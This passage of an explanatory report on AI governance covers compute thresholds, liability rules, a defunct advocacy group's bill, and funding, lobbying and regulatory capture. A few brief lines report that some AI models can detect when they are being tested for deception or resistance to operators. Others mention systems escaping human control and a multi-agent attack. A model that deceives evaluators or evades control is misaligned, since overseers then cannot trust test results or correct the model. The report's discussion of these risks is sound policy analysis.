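In the timing method IAPS proposed, a reply within 20 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 3,000 kilometres from the server. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 30 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because a congested network or a fault could also cause it. A workable rule has to specify how many slow replies justify an inspection, who operates the servers, and what happens to an owner who disconnects the chip.

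Nvidia has since done some of the technical work. In December 2025, Reuters reported that the company had built software that could estimate a chip's location partly from communication delays. But the software was optional, so smugglers would not install it. The location checks would be more useful if the government made them a condition of an export licence, with a penalty if a chip stops replying.

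Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm its product causes even if it was not careless. Green-Lowe wanted researchers to write a suitable law for each of the 50 states, since states make most American liability law. Strict liability is centuries old, and legal scholars had already worked out how it might apply to AI. The main obstacle is political, because developers would face large and unpredictable costs.

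The European Union has gone furthest, by extending an existing law. A directive it adopted in 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. In some cases, a court may presume the defect. A defect is hard to prove in a language model because it can give one user a harmful answer and the next a harmless one. In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that would let people sue over defective AI products, and the New York City Council's package of AI bills includes a right to sue developers for certain harms. These proposals are narrower than the general rule Green-Lowe had in mind, under which a developer might pay even for harm that no known safeguard could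 have prevented.

### What happened to the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy followed its director's advice and wrote a complete federal bill. The bill would have made companies pay for independent audits of their most advanced models, and a new office could have blocked any model whose audit it found inadequate. Wholesalers that sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter would have had to report the sales. Groups of people who had suffered at least $1 billion in damage from an AI disaster could have sued. The government could also have intervened if a system was escaping human control.

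Congressional staff kept asking the group drafting the bill which department would run the new office, a question the research literature had not answered. NIST looked like the obvious choice until the group spoke to people there and learned that NIST doesn't regulate companies and didn't want to start. The group concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office, which Senator Mitt Romney and several colleagues proposed in December 2024. A bill that Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the following September instead put the evaluation of advanced AI in the Department of Energy.

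The Center for AI Policy held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years. It says three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, including one that gave a safety office more power. But no member of Congress sponsored the group's own full bill. The group had decided against asking for a ban on superintelligence because staff responded to the idea with blank stares and soon ended the meeting. By September 2026, a senator and a representative had proposed such a ban, so judgements about which ideas politicians will listen to can go out of date as quickly as technical ones.

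The group closed in 2025. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* attributed the closure to a lack of funding. A former employee accepts part of the blame, saying that the group hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lost two founding members over its direction. The former employee also says that nobody really knows how much the group achieved. Green-Lowe responded to criticism that its accomplishments were hard to verify by saying that no donor had ever raised this with him and that he would gladly have taken donors to a meeting.

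The closure shows that a finished bill isn't enough, but one case can't show whether detailed bills attract sponsors, particularly when the organisation had problems of its own. Green-Lowe believed that a mediocre policy with a strong coalition behind it usually beats an excellent one that arrives while the news is about something else. He thought safety advocates had neither a concrete bill nor the contacts to promote one in the spring of 2023, when prominent scientists' warnings briefly alarmed Congress. His group wanted to have both ready for the next opportunity, but it couldn't pay its staff until then.

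Segerie argues that political will is now the main constraint, because companies and governments already neglect measures that experts know how to carry out. One is screening orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers don't unknowingly ship the parts of a dangerous virus. The US AI Action Plan supported screening, but Segerie says no law required it a year later. He also cites SaferAI, a group that rates developers' risk management. The highest score it gave was 35%, but a company that copied its rivals' best practices would have scored 59%.

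These ratings support part of his argument. The gap between 35% and 59% consists of measures that at least one company already takes, so they don't need to be invented. But the remaining 41 points are beyond anything the industry was doing, and some may need new research. Readers of the essay also doubted that current methods would work on future models, such as models that keep learning after release. Segerie answered that governments would find out sooner if they required the measures and collected the results.

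Segerie's first evidence on awareness considerably understated how often officials had heard about loss of control. He searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader then used a language model to search for the idea instead of the word and found that 108 submissions, about 7%, raised loss of control or similar dangers. Segerie checked again and found about nine that discussed human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

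### Rules that needed better methods

A sponsor can also adopt a proposal too early. In the 2024 paper *Position*, Reuel and colleagues compared what governments in the United States, the European Union and China wanted to do about AI with what researchers knew how to do. They found that many policies assumed tools that did not exist or did not work well enough. They called for research to fill these gaps and closer collaboration between technical researchers and policymakers. They also warned that badly grounded rules could keep smaller companies out of the market, because large developers can better afford to comply with vague or impractical requirements.

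Outside experts identified a gap in tracking changes to a model after its release. A regulator may approve a model in March, but the company can retrain it in April and keep the same name. Laws have partly narrowed this gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a new report when they release a substantially modified version of a frontier model, and the EU requires providers to keep their technical documentation up to date. These rules rely on the company to say what it changed.

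Outside checks have improved too, though less. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin showed in 2024 that a tester can send the same prompts to two versions of a model many times and compare the answers statistically. When they tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave a different pattern of answers from the original. They could make this comparison because Meta had published the original's weights. A regulator without a reference copy of a private model can tell that the model's answers have changed since last month, but can't tell whether the change made it more dangerous.

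Testing for dangerous abilities has made the most progress, at least for cyberattacks. By 2026 AISI could compare successive models on the same simulated network attack, as it did with Mythos. Tests of whether a model would deceive or resist its operators are much less settled, partly because some models can detect that they are being tested. A law could reasonably require tests for dangerous abilities today and set a pass mark, but doing the same for deception and resistance might leave companies with certificates that mean very little.

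### Calculating a compute threshold

Legislators who want to regulate only the most capable models have to specify which models those are. Several governments have done this using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The idea came from research showing that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Compute has a practical advantage over testing because a developer can calculate it before training starts and know in advance whether the law will apply.

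For the kind of model behind most chatbots, a good approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

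Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. About 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do this in 100 days. The numbers are close to those Meta published for its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024.

The EU applies its strictest duties for general-purpose AI to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. President Biden used a threshold of 10^26 in a 2023 executive order, and California later used the same threshold in SB 53. A model between the two thresholds would therefore face the EU's strictest duties but none of California's frontier duties.

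### What legal drafters had to add

To turn a formula into a rule, a government also has to decide whose computing counts, who has to report it and what happens when the number goes out of date. Each government answered these questions differently.

| | EU AI Act | 2023 US order | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^26 |
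| What counts | Cumulative training compute | Compute used in training | Original training plus the developer's later fine-tuning and other material changes |
| Additional test | The Commission can designate a less compute-intensive model | Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report | The heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Who can change it | The Commission | The Commerce Secretary | The legislature |
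| Status | In force | Revoked in January 2025 | In force since January 2026 |

The wording on later training matters more each year. Suppose the developer of the example model uses another 7 × 10^25 operations to improve it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. If only the original run counted, the model would stay well below California's threshold. But SB 53 adds the later training to the original run, so the total is 1.06 × 10^26 and the law applies.

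Drafters also had to decide what happens when one company modifies another's model. If every small change made the second company fully responsible, a business that adapted an open model to answer customers' questions might have to assess the risk of biological weapons. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the original training compute. For the example model, the second company takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations to modify it. This threshold is clear and easy to apply, but much smaller amounts of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

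Under the EU's rules, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risks even though it meets the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risks, using evidence such as test results and the number of business users. The threshold is therefore only a presumption, and the Commission needs staff who can judge when to depart from it.

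The Center for AI Policy's bill also relied partly on thresholds, and congressional staff sometimes objected that they would soon be obsolete. According to *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), another of Green-Lowe's articles, the bill would have created an Office of Standards to follow the technology and rewrite the thresholds. Officials could have added dangerous models that fell below the thresholds and exempted harmless ones above them. Members of the public could have asked the agency to act on a new threat, and it would have had to respond.

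Legislators don't always want to hand over this much power, and California's kept the final say over SB 53's definitions for themselves.

### Where compute thresholds fail

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. If that rate had continued, a developer in October 2026 could have matched a model trained with 10^26 operations in October 2023 by using about 4 × 10^24, less than half the EU's threshold.

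Legislation is slow compared with this. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Green-Lowe estimates that a federal bill introduced in May 2025 might, even with massive support, produce working regulations by October 2027. At Epoch AI's rate, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of about 12 in that time. States can be quicker. SB 53 took effect about a year after it was introduced.

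The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated the problem when it released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the formula uses the smaller number. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Yet V3 performed about as well as leading American models on many tests at the time. The Commission could have designated a model like this individually, but SB 53 has no such procedure.

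Thresholds also miss computing that happens after training. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have improved results by letting models work longer on each question. If two companies had identical models, the one that spent a hundred times as much on running its copy could solve much harder problems. Hundreds of agents worked together in the Hugging Face attack, but a training threshold doesn't account for how many copies of a model someone will run or what they can do together.

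The EU's threshold also increasingly covers too many models. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above 10^25 operations by June 2025. A model of the example's size was close to the frontier in mid-2024 and is now far behind it, but the law still presumes that it poses systemic risks. The Commission can raise the threshold, but the more efficient new models would then be even further below it.

Officials also have trouble checking the number. Companies rarely publish their parameter and token counts, and a regulator can't work them out from a chatbot's answers. The company does the calculation, and only an authority with the power to demand its records, such as the AI Office, can verify it.

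A compute threshold works best as a first filter for deciding which companies officials should look at. SB 53 adds a revenue test, which is easier to check because companies already report revenue to tax authorities and investors. However, that test exempts a small company with an unusually capable model. Defining the most dangerous models by what they can do instead would require every developer to run expensive tests to find out whether the law applied, and for some dangers no reliable test exists.

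Green-Lowe answers that an imperfect law still protects people until it becomes obsolete. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* he estimates that his group's proposals would cost the government about $60 million a year and the industry about $1 billion. If a human life is worth $1 million, he argues, a 0.1% chance of saving a billion people is worth $1 trillion. That result depends almost entirely on the 0.1%, which nobody knows how to measure. A law whose threshold misses the dangerous models might reduce the risk by much less, or even increase it if the public and legislators assumed the problem was solved.

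### Why conceptual work still matters

Compute thresholds are also a good reason to keep funding the abstract research that Green-Lowe considers too remote from lawmaking. Before anyone could draft a threshold, researchers had to establish that a model's abilities were related to the amount of computing used to train it, and that a government could observe that computing. In a 2023 paper, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, worked out how inspectors might check chips to detect a large training run, and how often they would need to check them. The paper did not include a draft bill, but Green-Lowe himself recommends it as a source of useful detail.

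Conceptual research can also change what a rule is about. For example, researchers were studying groups of AI agents before the Hugging Face attack made them an obvious concern for lawmakers. Clearer concepts might have shortened the dispute over discrimination in the EU's code of practice, which depended on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

Segerie accepts that some questions need more research, such as whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. He objects when people keep studying risks they already understand well enough to act on. It is hard to tell the two apart. Experts disagree about whether current safety methods will work on more capable models, and a law requiring those methods could divert companies' money from better ones.

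Mistakes in federal law tend to last, because Congress seldom repeals a whole statute. Drafters can reduce this risk by adding an expiry date, which forces legislators to look at the law again, or by letting an agency set the numbers. But a good law may lapse in a year when Congress is busy, and an agency may lack the staff to keep the numbers current.

People can also keep using a number long after they have forgotten the reason for it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has suggested banning lethal autonomous weapons that weigh less than 400 grams, to prevent swarms of small drones that hunt people while still allowing weapons that destroy tanks. Green-Lowe points out that the figure seems to come from the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which governments renounced exploding projectiles below that weight. If a treaty adopted the 400-gram limit, a manufacturer could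 avoid the ban by building a 450-gram drone. Setting a better limit would require research, done before drafting began, on how small such a weapon can be and how much explosive it needs.

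## Funding, industry influence and conflicts of interest

Governments pay some of the people who study AI policy, draft bills and take them to legislators, but much of the money for this work comes from foundations, wealthy individuals and AI companies. These donors can affect what officials hear without telling any adviser what to conclude.

Funders influence research partly by choosing which questions to fund. A foundation that fears engineered pandemics will pay for studies of how chatbots might help someone make a pathogen, and researchers who need salaries will propose more of them. After a few years, officials may have a dozen careful papers on that danger and one on errors in benefit claims, even though nobody has distorted a finding. AI companies have extra influence over research because they control much of the computing power and data. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius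 and colleagues, 2026) describes academics who draw company salaries while publishing under a university's name, and doctoral programmes that companies sponsor.

Money also affects who can take part. The three drafts of the EU's code of practice came out within four months. An AI company with a Brussels office could comment on all of them, but a rights group with one AI specialist had to drop other work to do so.

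Funding for training and placements may have the longest effect. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that everyone who had completed the Horizon fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. If that is roughly right, a grant for one or two years can affect who advises the government for much longer.

### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

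In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The grant-maker's main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to a summary of the report in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), the three senators leading the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers, also had such a fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI.

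Critics told Politico that the network would draw Congress's attention to long-term risks and away from rules on present harms, which would restrict technology companies sooner. Deborah Raji, who researches AI audits, objected to licensing in particular. She said only some companies could meet the requirements, so licensing would entrench the largest ones, several of which had ties to Open Philanthropy.

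Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation, although its founders had started the fellowship as consultants to the foundation. According to The New American, a right-wing magazine critical of the network, he also denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their host offices decide what they work on, and refuses money from donors who want the programme to produce specific policy outcomes. Some fellows worked on present harms, for example by auditing AI tools for equity.

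These replies deal with direct control, which is only part of the complaint. A foundation that doesn't choose the fellows can still have influence by choosing which fellowship to fund. Open Philanthropy had given almost $3 million for the 2022 fellows, and Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, so losing that one donor would probably have ended the programme.

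The charge that long-term risks drew attention away from present harms is harder to prove. Schumer's group of senators published its plan for AI in May 2024. Its most prominent request was for at least $32 billion a year in research spending, and it left most regulation to the committees. That was a poor result for anyone who wanted licences for frontier models. It also disappointed rights groups, but Congress had failed for years to pass a general privacy law before the fellowships existed.

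In 2025 survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about catastrophic risks from AI did not reduce concern about its present harms. Senators have limited time, however, so catastrophic risks could still displace present harms on a committee's schedule.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. According to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), Politico linked the order's reporting requirements for AI companies to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that RAND exists to research important subjects and share the results.

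Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million, which its president, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion. He put the money into a training programme on technology policy and a research fund. In the month Biden signed the order, RAND received another $10.5 million on the same terms, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

Donors who make gifts like these decide who gets the money, even though they leave the choice of projects to the recipient. Matheny had worked on technology and security in the White House and at two research bodies, and Open Philanthropy cited that record as a reason for the gift. The White House might have consulted his staff without the gift, so RAND's influence on the order is weak evidence that the money affected policy. The order also had whole sections on civil rights, workers and consumers, so the reporting requirements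 evidently did not keep it from addressing present harms.

Open Philanthropy kept funding RAND after the criticism, giving it $2.5 million for training and research and then $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Its four gifts to RAND total $24.5 million.

Critics have broadened their complaint since 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* objects that Horizon fellows have worked on policies the effective altruism movement favours, and points to the movement's support for controls on chip exports to China. Those controls reduce chip makers' sales, so this criticism is hard to reconcile with the earlier charge that the network served the technology industry.

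Disclosure has improved less than one might expect from the size of the dispute. Anyone can add up these gifts because Open Philanthropy itself published them. But the text of a Senate bill still doesn't show whether a fellow helped write it or who paid the fellow.

### What counts as regulatory capture

Raji's objection to licensing follows the economist George Stigler's well-known 1971 theory that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance because it keeps competitors out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who hurry to protect the public from AI may expose the public to regulatory capture, in which policy serves the regulated industry because of its influence.

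*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition of capture that also covers companies weakening or preventing rules. Under this definition, a policy outcome counts as capture only if it is against the public interest and industry influence helped produce it, so successful lobbying for a good policy doesn't count.

California's SB 53 shows how hard this definition is to apply. Opposition helped remove the bill's annual audits, but nobody knows whether those audits would have found dangers or merely cost money, so it is unclear whether the public lost by their removal.

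Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about how companies influence American policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer discussion towards some problems and away from others or set the measurements that everyone uses. Thirteen mentioned advocacy aimed at legislators, ten mentioned academic capture, and nine mentioned companies' control over the information officials receive. The experts worried most that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that put too much weight on some goals.

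These counts show what the experts had noticed, not which method works best. The sample was small, at seventeen people, and included no industry representatives, who might have described the same meetings as useful technical advice. Wei and colleagues accept that regulators need some of that advice. They also doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, since companies and investors make such accusations against rules they dislike.

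### Counting capture in the news

Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin led the larger study (Trinity College Dublin, *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat*). Her co-authors included researchers at Edinburgh, Delft and Carnegie Mellon universities. They presented it in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

Researchers drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles. Experts in the group had collected 25 of the articles. The other 75 were Reuters articles from periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. Two people labelled each article separately, then discussed their disagreements. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

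Labelling the articles required a lot of judgement. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers picked the articles. They found lobbying in 40% of the experts' collection but only 3% of the Reuters articles. They found former officials or company staff in conflicting jobs in 24% of the experts' collection and 5% of the Reuters articles.

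The list includes "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", which are attempts to persuade. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, a company's exaggeration of its product counts as capture only if policy changes and the public is worse off. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers add that they cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence. The 249 instances are best used as a catalogue of tactics that an official might recognise.

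### Lobbying

Lobbyists in Washington earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Frontier model developers are still increasing their lobbying budgets. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

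From July to September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on US lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a quarterly record for each. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, put the total at $7.5 million, but the companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) explains that Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying while the other two use the lobbying law's, so their figures are only roughly comparable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*, Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, so Anthropic now lobbies on a similar scale to a far older company.

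Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that spending alone doesn't show what a company wanted or whether it succeeded. The subjects OpenAI lobbied on included antitrust protection for competitors that share information, which is close to one of the safety policies that Green-Lowe wanted someone to draft. But Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute says in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) that the companies have lobbied as much to deter regulation as to win government support for their industry.

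### Campaign money on both sides

Much more money went into the congressional elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Its donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported that Public First's political committee had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

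Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. An earlier CNBC count, based on election filings up to 20 October, gave lower totals but also put the groups that want stronger safeguards slightly ahead. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reported that Meta had set up two super PACs, one of which pledged "tens of millions" for state elections.

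Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, but many ran in safe seats and would have won without its money. The groups clashed most directly over Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who ran for a seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First's side spent about $15 million for him. He lost the primary 39% to 35%, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

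That defeat caused problems for the winners. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to support Byron Donalds for governor, and he then supported state AI rules. Campaign spending doesn't guarantee a politician's support, but opponents of regulation need fewer allies than supporters do, because a bill has to pass both chambers of Congress and a determined minority can stop it.

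The table sets these sums beside the money of non-profit organisations that advise on policy.

| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, elections | More than $63 million | 2026 midterms |
| Leading the Future, elections | At least $54 million | 2026 midterms |
| Open Philanthropy, four gifts to RAND | $24.5 million | From 2023 |
| Nvidia, federal lobbying | $6.04 million | January to September 2026 |
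| Anthropic, federal lobbying | $5.64 million | January to September 2026 |
| OpenAI, federal lobbying | $3.75 million | January to September 2026 |
| Horizon, all spending | $2.66 million | First independent year |

Some non-profit advice is well funded compared with industry lobbying. The gifts to RAND exceed what Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in nine months, though RAND spends its money on research and training. But industry employs more people to talk to legislators. Six companies, including Alphabet and Meta, employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), while Green-Lowe (2025) estimated that AI governance advocates nationwide amounted to about 56 full-time staff. Many of the 307 also work on taxes, competition and other subjects, so the gap on AI is smaller than these numbers suggest.

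### Donors with shares in AI companies

Some of the largest donors to AI safety work also own stakes in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds many safety organisations, led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Open Philanthropy committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation at the time, joined OpenAI's board and later went to work for Anthropic, which his wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded.

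These ties give outsiders a reason to suspect that safety groups will go easy on Anthropic or favour rules it can already meet. The suspicion is fair, but share ownership alone can't confirm it, since a donor may have bought the shares because he thought the company was careful. The groups' actions when they disagree with their donors' company are better evidence. In one case, Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation still sponsored SB 1047, a bill that Anthropic wanted weakened.

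Anthropic's donation to Public First raises a more direct conflict, because a company that new rules would cover is paying to elect people who will write them. Raji's worry about entrenching large companies is relevant here, but the state laws passed so far give little reason for it. California and New York put their heaviest duties on the largest developers, a group that includes Anthropic and leaves out most potential rivals. A federal licensing law might be more likely to entrench large companies.

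### Evaluators and people who change sides

An evaluator that charges developers for its tests depends on their repeat business. Wei and colleagues list this dependence among the risks of capture, because companies can influence auditors and standards bodies as well as governments. Refusing payment only partly solves the problem. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Like AISI, METR depends on developers' willingness to give it access.

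People also move between companies, charities and government, taking knowledge and loyalties with them. Birhane and colleagues found ten such cases in their articles, six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. Four involved officials who held a stake in a company while in office. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, the French AI company. American companies recruit from both parties. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump* describes former White House advisers who joined an AI company, and OpenAI hired a former Trump adviser to lead its energy policy, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

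Someone's former employer does not reliably indicate their views. Zwetsloot observes that some people who leave AI companies become critics of them, as did the former insiders who testified in New York in October 2026. The prospect of a future job is often a greater concern. An official who hopes to work at Anthropic or OpenAI has a reason to help that company while in office, and a register of past jobs would not show this.

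### Disclosure, recusal, public money and varied panels

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and would fix some clear gaps. An agency that asked commenters to name their main donors could spot the pattern that Bertrand and colleagues found, in which non-profits echo the companies that fund them. The gap is larger in campaign finance, where Leading the Future's non-profit arm can run advertisements about AI policy without naming its donors. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) says that the side that wants tougher rules has transparency problems too.

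People don't always know how to adjust for a disclosed conflict of interest. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers were paid more when the guess was too high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the volunteers didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. An official is better placed than those volunteers if a second adviser with a different donor can check what the first one says.

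Recusal, which means staying out of a decision because of a personal interest, suits narrow decisions. An official who owns Nvidia shares can leave a chip export licence to a colleague. Recusal would have worked badly for Ian Hogarth, the chair of AISI, who had a stake in Anthropic, because the institute regularly tests the company's models. Selling the stake was the better answer. Recusal is also impractical when one donor supports much of a field. If everyone whose employer had received money from Open Philanthropy withdrew, a panel on catastrophic risk might lose most of its specialists. A government can also lose specialists by treating a past job as disqualifying, as apparently happened when Collin Burns was removed from CAISI over his work for Anthropic.

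Public funding would reduce the dependence on donors. Zwetsloot himself says that fellowships are not a long-term solution and that government needs permanent expertise of its own. In 2023 most Horizon fellows earned $105,000 a year, so paying 100 of them that salary would cost $10.5 million a year, the same amount Open Philanthropy gave RAND that October. Wei and colleagues also recommend paying regulators more and giving academics computing power so that they don't have to ask companies for it.

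There is unusually good evidence that it matters who pays an inspector. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who checked their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the auditors' measurements. The auditors became far less likely to report a polluting factory as clean, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of payment mattered on its own. A government could still copy the whole arrangement for AI evaluators by charging developers a fee and assigning the testers itself.

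Public money makes advisers depend on politicians. Congress cut off funding for its own technology advisers, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. NIST changed its AI consortium's priorities after a change of president, and the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Some private funding is therefore useful because it keeps critics of the government employed.

A varied panel can limit the influence of any single donor, including government, but only if whoever appoints the members checks who funds them. Four experts from a think tank, a university, a charity and a fellowship programme may look like a broad group even if they all rely on Coefficient Giving. An appointing body can ask candidates for the sources of their income and research funding over, say, the last three years, then make sure that no single donor or company has paid or funded most of the members.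 It should also include people who have studied the harms that the main donors neglect, and pay members whose employers can't afford to lend them.

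## How much outside advice changes decisions

Donors, governments and AI companies pay for a lot of policy advice, but it is hard to tell how much that advice changes decisions. Advisers have reason to claim successes, because their next grant may depend on doing so. Governments rarely say what persuaded them. Even when an adviser was clearly the first to propose a measure, the government might have adopted it anyway. More than one group may also have a plausible claim to the credit, as the governor's working group and the bill's sponsors both did after California passed SB 53.

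### Process tracing, surveys and trials

A researcher who uses process tracing studies one decision in detail. Suppose a safety group says that its briefing persuaded a minister to make companies report AI incidents. The researcher works out what must be true if the group is right, then reads the documents and interviews the people involved. The briefing must have come before the reporting duty appeared in the draft, and someone working on the draft must have known about it. The claim is wrong if either condition fails, and it could still be wrong if both hold, because other people may have asked for the same duty. An email in which the drafter says he took the clause from the briefing would be much stronger evidence. The researcher must also test other explanations, such as pressure from another department, in the same way.

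This method suits AI policy because it works for one-off decisions. But it depends on records, and British government files normally reach the National Archives only after 20 years.

Surveys cover many more decisions and show what officials believe influences them. But officials can forget what influenced them, and they may prefer to credit a research report rather than a phone call from a party donor.

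In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which decision-makers receive advice, then compare what the two groups do. Because the groups differ only by chance before the advice is given, a large enough difference afterwards is probably due to the advice. A trial needs many decision-makers facing similar choices, so researchers can't use one to study decisions that only the White House makes.

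Good trials of ways to help policymakers use evidence are rare. In *What works to increase the use of evidence for policy decision-making*, Nduku, Stevenson and colleagues (2025) found only 18 studies, from any country, that compared policymakers who received such help with others who did not. Only seven measured whether policymakers then used evidence, mostly from policymakers' own reports. Nduku and colleagues also looked at 152 studies from poorer countries, most of them qualitative, but very few tried to establish thoroughly what the help had contributed.

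### Brazilian mayors and tax reminders

One of the strongest trials took place at a convention for newly elected Brazilian mayors in late 2016. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021) randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local presenter described research in which such letters increased tax compliance, showed a sample and gave out a short policy brief. About 38% of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

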